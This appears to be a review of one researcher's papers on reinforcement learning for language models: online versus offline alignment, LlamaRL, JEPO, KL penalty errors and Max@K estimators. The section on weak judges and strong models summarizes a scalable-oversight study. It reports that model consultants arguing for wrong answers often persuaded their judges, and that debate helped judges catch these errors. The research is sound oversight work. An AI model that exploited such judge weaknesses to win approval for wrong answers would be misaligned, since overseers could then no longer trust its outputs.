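Offline preference optimization is a form of off-policy learning, the subject of much of Tang's earlier work. The policy learns from a fixed set of responses even as it changes during training. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined whether this affects performance. Tang initiated the project, ran experiments and wrote the draft.

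An agent that plays a video game for longer gains new information because the game returns a real score. Online RLHF instead scores new responses with a model trained on the same preference pairs available to an offline method, so there was no obvious reason to expect online training to perform better.

The experiments covered summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, the last based on comparisons from Chatbot Arena. A "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled the response pairs in place of human raters. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these labels with the IPO loss. The online method used the labels to train a proxy preference model of the same size, then applied the IPO loss to pairs of responses sampled from the current policy and labelled by the proxy. Tang and colleagues compared the two methods' win rates, as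 judged by the golden model, at equal KL divergence from the starting model.

Both methods improved before getting worse as they over-optimized an imperfect signal. At the same KL divergence, the online method generally did better, and it peaked higher on all four tasks, with the largest differences in summarization and helpfulness. If anything, the comparison favoured the offline method, which could use several learning rates, regularization strengths and training lengths, while the online method used one fixed configuration. However, the comparison didn't equalize the amount of computation, and online training requires more.

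Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for the gap between online and offline training. One was that online training covers a wider range of responses. To test this, they saved every pair of responses from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained an offline policy on them. This brought little improvement except on the chat task, where it nearly closed the gap. Replaying the same data in its original order reproduces the online run exactly, so the policy must benefit from training on responses it is currently likely to produce. A small amount of shuffling did not hurt performance.

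Another possible explanation was that the original responses were too poor. But training the offline policy instead on pairs from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, made it only slightly better than the starting model.

The third was that online training benefits from a better classifier. The proxy preference models did classify pairs more accurately, at about 70% to 90% on their training data, while offline policies used as classifiers peaked at about 70%. But a policy's accuracy as a classifier was a poor guide to the quality of its responses. Online policies classified fewer than half the pairs in the original dataset correctly and still produced better responses. Offline training made the preferred responses in the dataset less likely, but improved classification by making the rejected ones even less likely.

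The fourth explanation was that the gap came from losses that contrast a good response with a bad one. Tang and colleagues switched to a loss that imitates the better response of each pair. The gap remained on two of three tasks and mostly disappeared on chat. With this loss, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so coverage explained the gap better than it had with IPO.

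The last hypothesis was that larger models would close the gap. It narrowed only slowly with policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The gap between online training and training on shuffled online data shrank faster on two of three tasks.

Offline training benefited from data close to the starting model. Pairs with at least one response from that model worked better than pairs drawn entirely from later policies. Tang and colleagues concluded that on-policy sampling is fundamentally important, but did not conclude that offline methods must perform worse, since a dataset refreshed often enough makes training effectively online. The main limits they list are that they used only open datasets in a controlled setting and did not test state-of-the-art models.

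Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attribute more of iterative DPO's advantage over offline DPO to its separate preference model. Offline DPO has no such model and estimates preferences from the policy's own probabilities. Iterative DPO trains one and uses it to label new responses from the policy, over three rounds in this paper. In experiments with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the separate model estimated preferences more accurately and was better at picking the best and worst of several responses.

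Zhang and colleagues then built an offline method, DP3O, which keeps the original responses but adds the separate model's estimated probabilities to the training labels. Average win rates were 63.3% for DPO, 68.0% for DP3O and 72.7% for iterative DPO, so better labels alone closed about half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. They also found that iterative training depends heavily on its preference model. When they flipped 45% of the original labels, iterative DPO's win rate fell to 11.3%, far below ordinary DPO's 37.6%.

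Zhang and colleagues write that earlier studies overlooked the quality of the reward model. This criticism is only partly fair to Tang and colleagues, who measured the proxy's accuracy but didn't vary its quality. The preference model alone is also hard to reconcile with their shuffling experiment, in which offline IPO still fell clearly short on three of the four tasks even though the shuffled pairs already carried the proxy's labels. The two explanations work better together than either does alone, because a separate preference model supplies better labels and fresh sampling applies them to the responses the policy currently gives. Zhang and colleagues accept that on-policy data probably contributes. How much each factor matters likely depends on the loss, the task and the models, all of which differed between the two studies.

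### Weak judges and strong models

All these methods need a judge who can tell better responses from worse ones, which gets harder as models become more capable than the people judging them. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let a weaker judge supervise a more capable system. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) tested several. Zachary Kenton and Noah Siegel led the work. Tang, ninth of its eleven authors, describes it in *News* as "led by my excellent collaborators".

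In debate, two copies of a strong model, Gemini Pro 1.5, argued for opposite answers to a question. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask it questions. In direct answering, the judge had no help. The judges were four language models, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. The study covered nine tasks with 128 questions each.

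Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy across the tasks. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, debate also improved on direct answering for every judge except Gemma 7B, though giving the judge the article worked better still. On text questions where the debaters and the judge had the same information, such as mathematics and logic, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made the weakest and strongest judges less accurate than direct answering. Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, the two judges of intermediate strength, as the most informative, and for them debate had a small benefit or none on these questions.

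They also tested letting the strong model choose its own side, which is closer to how such a method would work in training. Judges tended to believe a consultant whether it was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. In debate, judges were much better at noticing when the model had chosen the wrong answer, though somewhat less accurate when it had chosen the right one.

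Even the strongest judge sometimes failed to follow a good argument. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic-task debates in which it had chosen wrongly. In 11 of them, it had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. More persuasive debaters raised accuracy only a little.

The study used no human judges and prompted existing models to debate without training them for it. It therefore can't show whether training through debate would make models more honest, which is the main reason for interest in the method. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes later work by Engels and others (2025) on how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap in ability between overseer and model. The 2026 paper proposes a protocol with formal guarantees for overseeing agents during deployment, and presents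 the protocol as a complement to debate.

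## Meta, Mistral and Anthropic, from 2024

Tang moved from DeepMind to Meta in 2024, probably in the second half. The scalable oversight paper came out in July, and in December Meta released Llama 3.3, the first Llama model Tang worked on. At Meta, Tang led the prototype and the algorithms for online RL, then helped a small team scale up the training for Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. Tang describes Llama 3.3 as the first Llama model trained with a large-scale RL system. Llama 4, released in April 2025, uses only part of its network for each piece of text. Tang says training it with RL required changes to the algorithms and the infrastructure.

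Tang then researched reasoning at Mistral. Tang had probably moved there by June 2025, because a paper from that month labels Tang's contribution "Work done while at Meta GenAI". Mistral released Magistral, its first reasoning model, in the same month. Tang gave the team all the credit for that model and claimed a core contribution only to Magistral 1.2, from September 2025.

Tang was on Anthropic's pre-training team by June 2026 and had probably joined by February. That month Tang publicly congratulated the team behind Claude Opus 4.6, and Tang's earlier announcements of this kind were all about models from Tang's own employer. Tang praised Claude Mythos in April. Neither comment shows what Tang worked on, and Tang's list of model contributions included no Claude model as of March 2026. Agrawal's outdated page still placed Tang at Google DeepMind in London in July 2026.

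### LlamaRL

RL for a language model repeats three steps. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts, a program or a reward model scores them, and a trainer adjusts the model's weights. Simple systems run these steps in turn on the same GPUs, so training waits for generation, and a GPU that finishes its responses early sits idle until the longest response is done.

*LlamaRL* (Wu et al., 2025) describes Meta's alternative. Tang shares first authorship with Bo Wu, Sid Wang and Jia Ding. One group of GPUs, the generator, produces responses with slightly older weights while another, the trainer, updates the model on the previous batch. At the end of each step, the generator sends its responses to the trainer and receives new weights, which takes 2.3 seconds for a model with 405 billion parameters. When a response is very long, the generator saves the unfinished text and continues it in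 a later step.

The trainer therefore always learns from text written by an earlier version of the model. This is the same off-policy problem that Tang had studied in Atari agents, and the remedy is similar. The generator records the probability $\mu$ that it gave each token, which is a word or part of a word. The trainer computes the token's probability $\pi$ under the current weights and makes the update

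$$\sum_t \min\left(\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)},\,\rho\right) A\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t),$$

where $A$ is the response's reward minus the average reward of all the responses to the same prompt. If the generator gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the current model gives it 0.4, the ratio is 4. With the cap $\rho$ at 2, the token counts double instead of fourfold. Caps between 2 and 10 generally worked well. The method never multiplies the ratios of successive tokens, so the weights can't explode over a long response, but this also means that the correction is only partial.

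Wu and colleagues compared LlamaRL with a synchronous system in the style of the open-source framework DeepSpeed-Chat. Both systems used the same algorithm, low-level optimizations and number of GPUs (256 for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the largest). The table gives the seconds per training step.

| Model size | Synchronous baseline | LlamaRL | LlamaRL with 8-bit generator |
|---|---|---|---|
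| 8 billion | 22.5 | 8.9 | – |
| 70 billion | 82.3 | 26.2 | 20.7 |
| 405 billion | 635.8 | 100.5 | 59.5 |

LlamaRL achieved a speed-up of 10.7 times over the baseline for the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. Part of this comes from storing the generator's weights as 8-bit numbers, and without that the speed-up is 6.3 times. Most of the rest comes from flexibility in how the models are split across GPUs. The baseline had to split the largest model across 64 GPUs for both training and generation. LlamaRL took 240.8 seconds per step when it split each copy across 32 GPUs, and 100.5 seconds with 16 GPUs per copy and more responses in progress at once.

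The paper also proves that a system of this kind can always beat a synchronous one on the same hardware. Suppose that, for each response, training needs 3 GPUs for 1 second and generation needs 1 GPU for 2 seconds. On separate GPUs, a response takes 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 GPU-seconds. If both jobs have to share the memory of the same 4 GPUs, it takes 4 × (1 + 2) = 12 GPU-seconds. The measured times are better evidence than the proof, which assumes that processing time depends only on batch size and so ignores any speed the synchronous system gains by splitting a model across more GPUs.

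The older data did not seem to hurt the results. On the test sets of MATH and GSM8K, two collections of maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with LlamaRL did about as well as one trained synchronously. It did slightly better on a 500-problem subset of MATH, though this may be partly chance. The correction mattered more when Wu and colleagues trained on more complicated mixtures of data. Training at 8 and 70 billion parameters was sometimes unstable without the correction but stable with it.

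### JEPO

When a maths problem has a short answer, a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one and give a reward of 1 or 0, but a proof several paragraphs long has no such verifiable reward. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (NeurIPS 2025), Tang, Wang and colleagues proposed JEPO, a method that needs only a reference answer, not a program that can check the model's. Tang, Wang and Lovish Madaan were at Meta GenAI, Madaan jointly with University College London. Munos was by then at FAIR, another research group at Meta.

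The model first writes a chain of thought $c$, its reasoning, and then an answer. The dataset contains the reference answer $a^*$ but not the reasoning that should lead to it, so JEPO treats the reasoning as a hidden variable. The probability that the model gives $a^*$ to a question $x$ is an average over all the chains of thought it might write. Ideally, training would raise the log of this average, but samples don't give an unbiased estimate of its gradient. They do for a lower bound, which comes from Jensen's inequality:

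$$\log \mathbb{E}_c\big[\pi(a^*|x,c)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_c\big[\log \pi(a^*|x,c)\big].$$

Suppose the model is equally likely to take either of two reasoning paths, which lead to the right answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The mean probability is 0.5, and its log is −0.69. The logs of the two probabilities are −0.11 and −2.30, and their mean is −1.20. The difference, 0.51, is the KL divergence from the model's even mix of paths to the nine-to-one mix among its correct answers.

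The gradient of the bound has two parts. One is an RL update that uses $\log\pi(a^*|x,c)$ as the reward for writing $c$. If the model samples both paths and each path's reward is compared with the other's, the good path gets +2.20 and the bad one −2.20, so the model learns to take the good path more often. The other part is ordinary supervised learning, which makes the reference answer more likely after the reasoning the model has just written.

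Averaging the probabilities of several samples before taking the log makes the bound tighter. In the example, the bound rises from −1.20 with one sample to −0.95 with two and −0.80 with four. The main experiments use four samples.

A built-in weakness of JEPO is that it rewards only the reference wording. A good checking program can accept both "pi" and "3.1415926", while JEPO raises the probability of whichever one is in the dataset. Tang and colleagues therefore expect ordinary RL to do better wherever a good checker exists.

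They tested the method on Llama 3.1 models with three kinds of data:

- **Checkable answers (MATH):** RL with a checking program earned more reward on the training problems, but the multi-sample version of JEPO did about as well on the test set at 8 billion parameters. At 70 billion, JEPO did modestly better, reaching about 70% accuracy.
- **Partly checkable answers (Numina):** The checker couldn't handle at least 40% of about 22,000 training examples. RL improved slightly faster when the same checker graded the test. When a language model also graded the answers that the checker had rejected, JEPO finished slightly ahead, especially on the uncheckable part. A combination that used JEPO only when none of the sampled answers earned a reward did well on both measures.
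- **Proofs (Numina-proof):** JEPO gave the reference proofs in the test set a higher probability than supervised fine-tuning did, at both model sizes and after the same number of passes through the data.

The proof result is the most relevant to the paper's aim, but also the weakest. Tang and colleagues did not grade any proofs written by the model, because even frontier models at the time were poor at grading them. They instead measured the probability the model gave to the reference proof, which is also what JEPO trains it to raise. The experiment therefore shows that writing some reasoning first helps a model predict a human proof, but does not show that it can write a valid one. JEPO has to generate several chains of thought per example, so it takes more computation than supervised fine-tuning for the same number of passes.

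The supervised part of the update mattered a lot for proofs. When Tang and colleagues removed it, progress levelled off at a worse score. On MATH, giving it a small weight worked better, because a large one encouraged the model to memorize answers regardless of its reasoning. They suggest that the reasoning before a short answer usually contains the full solution, while the reasoning before a proof is only an outline, so the model still has to learn to write the proof.

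### Errors in the KL penalty

LlamaRL and JEPO can both include a KL penalty. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, argue that many programs implement this penalty incorrectly. They write that the problem might affect the open-source projects TRL and Open Instruct, and they found it in the published pseudocode for DeepSeek's popular GRPO algorithm.

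The KL divergence is the average of the log-ratio $\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ over every response $y$ the model might give. There are too many responses to compute this exactly, so programs estimate it from a few samples. Many then put the estimate in the loss function and let software differentiate it. But changing the model changes both the log-ratio of each response and how often the model gives that response. The software treats the samples as fixed, so it misses the second effect.

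For the plain log-ratio, that leaves nothing. The reference model is fixed, so the derivative of the log-ratio is $\nabla\log\pi(y)$, and its average is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla\sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Suppose a model gives two responses probabilities of $p=0.8$ and $1-p=0.2$, and the reference gives each 0.5. The derivatives of the two log-ratios with respect to $p$ are 1.25 and −5. Their probability-weighted average is 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 5 = 0, so the incorrect penalty, which uses these derivatives, only adds noise. The true derivative of the KL divergence is $\log 4$, or 1.39, so a correct penalty would push $p$ down towards 0.5.

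GRPO uses a less noisy estimate, which adds $\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}-1$ to the log-ratio. The extra term averages to zero, so the estimate is still correct on average. But when software differentiates it, only the extra term contributes on average, which gives the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the model. In the example, this gradient is 1.88 instead of 1.39. Tang and Munos call this effect "completely incidental". Doubling the extra term leaves the average estimate unchanged but doubles the strength of the penalty.

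This penalty also leads to a different final policy, with the same formula as the one Tang and others found in 2020 behind AlphaZero's search. In the AlphaZero example, that policy gave the better action a probability of about 85% at a penalty strength of 0.1, while the penalty that programmers intend would give it 97%.

One simple way to get the right gradient is to differentiate half the square of the log-ratio, even though that quantity is a biased estimate of the KL divergence. In the example, this gives exactly 1.39.

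The other pitfall is ignoring a token's effect on the rest of the sequence. Many programs do this by calculating a separate penalty for each token, taking the text before it as given. Suppose the trained model and the reference are equally likely to begin a response with a certain word, but the trained model then continues in a way the reference almost never would. A token-by-token penalty doesn't discourage the opening word at all. The full gradient accounts for what follows by multiplying each token's $\nabla\log\pi$ by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response.

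How much this matters depends on how far the model is from the one it is compared with. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with a weak KL penalty. The GRPO-style version and the correct token-level version reached similar rewards at similar KL divergences, probably because the two directions of KL divergence are nearly equal when the models are close. The plain log-ratio version, which applies no penalty on average, had the largest divergence for the same reward. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that was initially very different from it. The GRPO-style loss made little progress, the correct token-level loss reduced the divergence, and the full sequence gradient reduced it faster.

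In a paper from about the same time, Yifan Zhang and others also noticed that the GRPO-style loss penalizes the opposite KL divergence. They discussed it as one of several possible designs, whereas Tang and Munos called it a bug.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, cite Tang and Munos and tested the consequences more widely. They trained Qwen and Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on MATH. A program can put the estimate in the loss, where software differentiates it, or subtract it from the reward, where it acts as a fixed number. They tried both places with both estimates:

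| Estimate | Place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log-ratio | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| Plain log-ratio | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| Less noisy estimate | Reward | Wrong | Collapsed |
| Less noisy estimate (GRPO) | Loss | Wrong | Stable |

Of the two stable versions, the correct one scored higher on every task. The average relative gain for Qwen was 6% on maths and 19% on science questions unlike the training data, and for Llama it was 16% and 4%. This suggests that the choice can matter more in ordinary RL than Tang and Munos found, although they compared training reward at equal KL divergence, while Shah and colleagues compared accuracy on new problems after a fixed amount of training.

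Shah and colleagues also tested asynchronous training, which LlamaRL uses. None of the four versions has a correct gradient in this setting, because the responses come from an older model. The two stable versions still prevented the instability that occurred without a penalty, and the plain log-ratio in the reward again scored higher.

DeepSeek has since changed its own penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies the estimate by the ratio of a token's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it. The ratio's derivative isn't zero even when the ratio equals 1, so differentiating it supplies the missing part of the gradient. DeepSeek says the old version could give unlimited weight to certain tokens, which made training noisy and unstable. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) contains the same derivations as Tang and Munos's paper for the plain and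 squared estimates, and combines the value of the less noisy estimate with the gradient of the squared one.

### Other papers and public statements

Tang lists several other papers on RL for language models from this period. AGRO, which Tang and Munos led, is a fine-tuning algorithm that can learn from both on-policy and off-policy responses. Charles Arnal led an analysis of Asymmetric REINFORCE, which treats positive and negative rewards differently when the data is off-policy. Tang, Kunhao Zheng and Munos jointly led a paper on training a model directly for the way people will use it, for example when it gets several attempts and only the best one counts.

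*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) builds on a formula from that last paper. Max@K is the expected reward of the best of K responses. Tang and co-authors subtracted the best reward among the other responses, so in later work based on this idea, a response gets credit only if its reward is higher than all the others. Because this credit is never negative, the gradient is noisier than it needs to be. Takashiro and colleagues subtract a further term so that the credits in each batch average zero. Compared with an earlier method without this term, theirs reduced gradient variance by 77% on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. It also improved how often at least one of 256 attempts was correct, by 2.4% on that model and 5.2% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

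Tang has not set out a position on AI risk, safety policy or governance on the personal site or in these papers.
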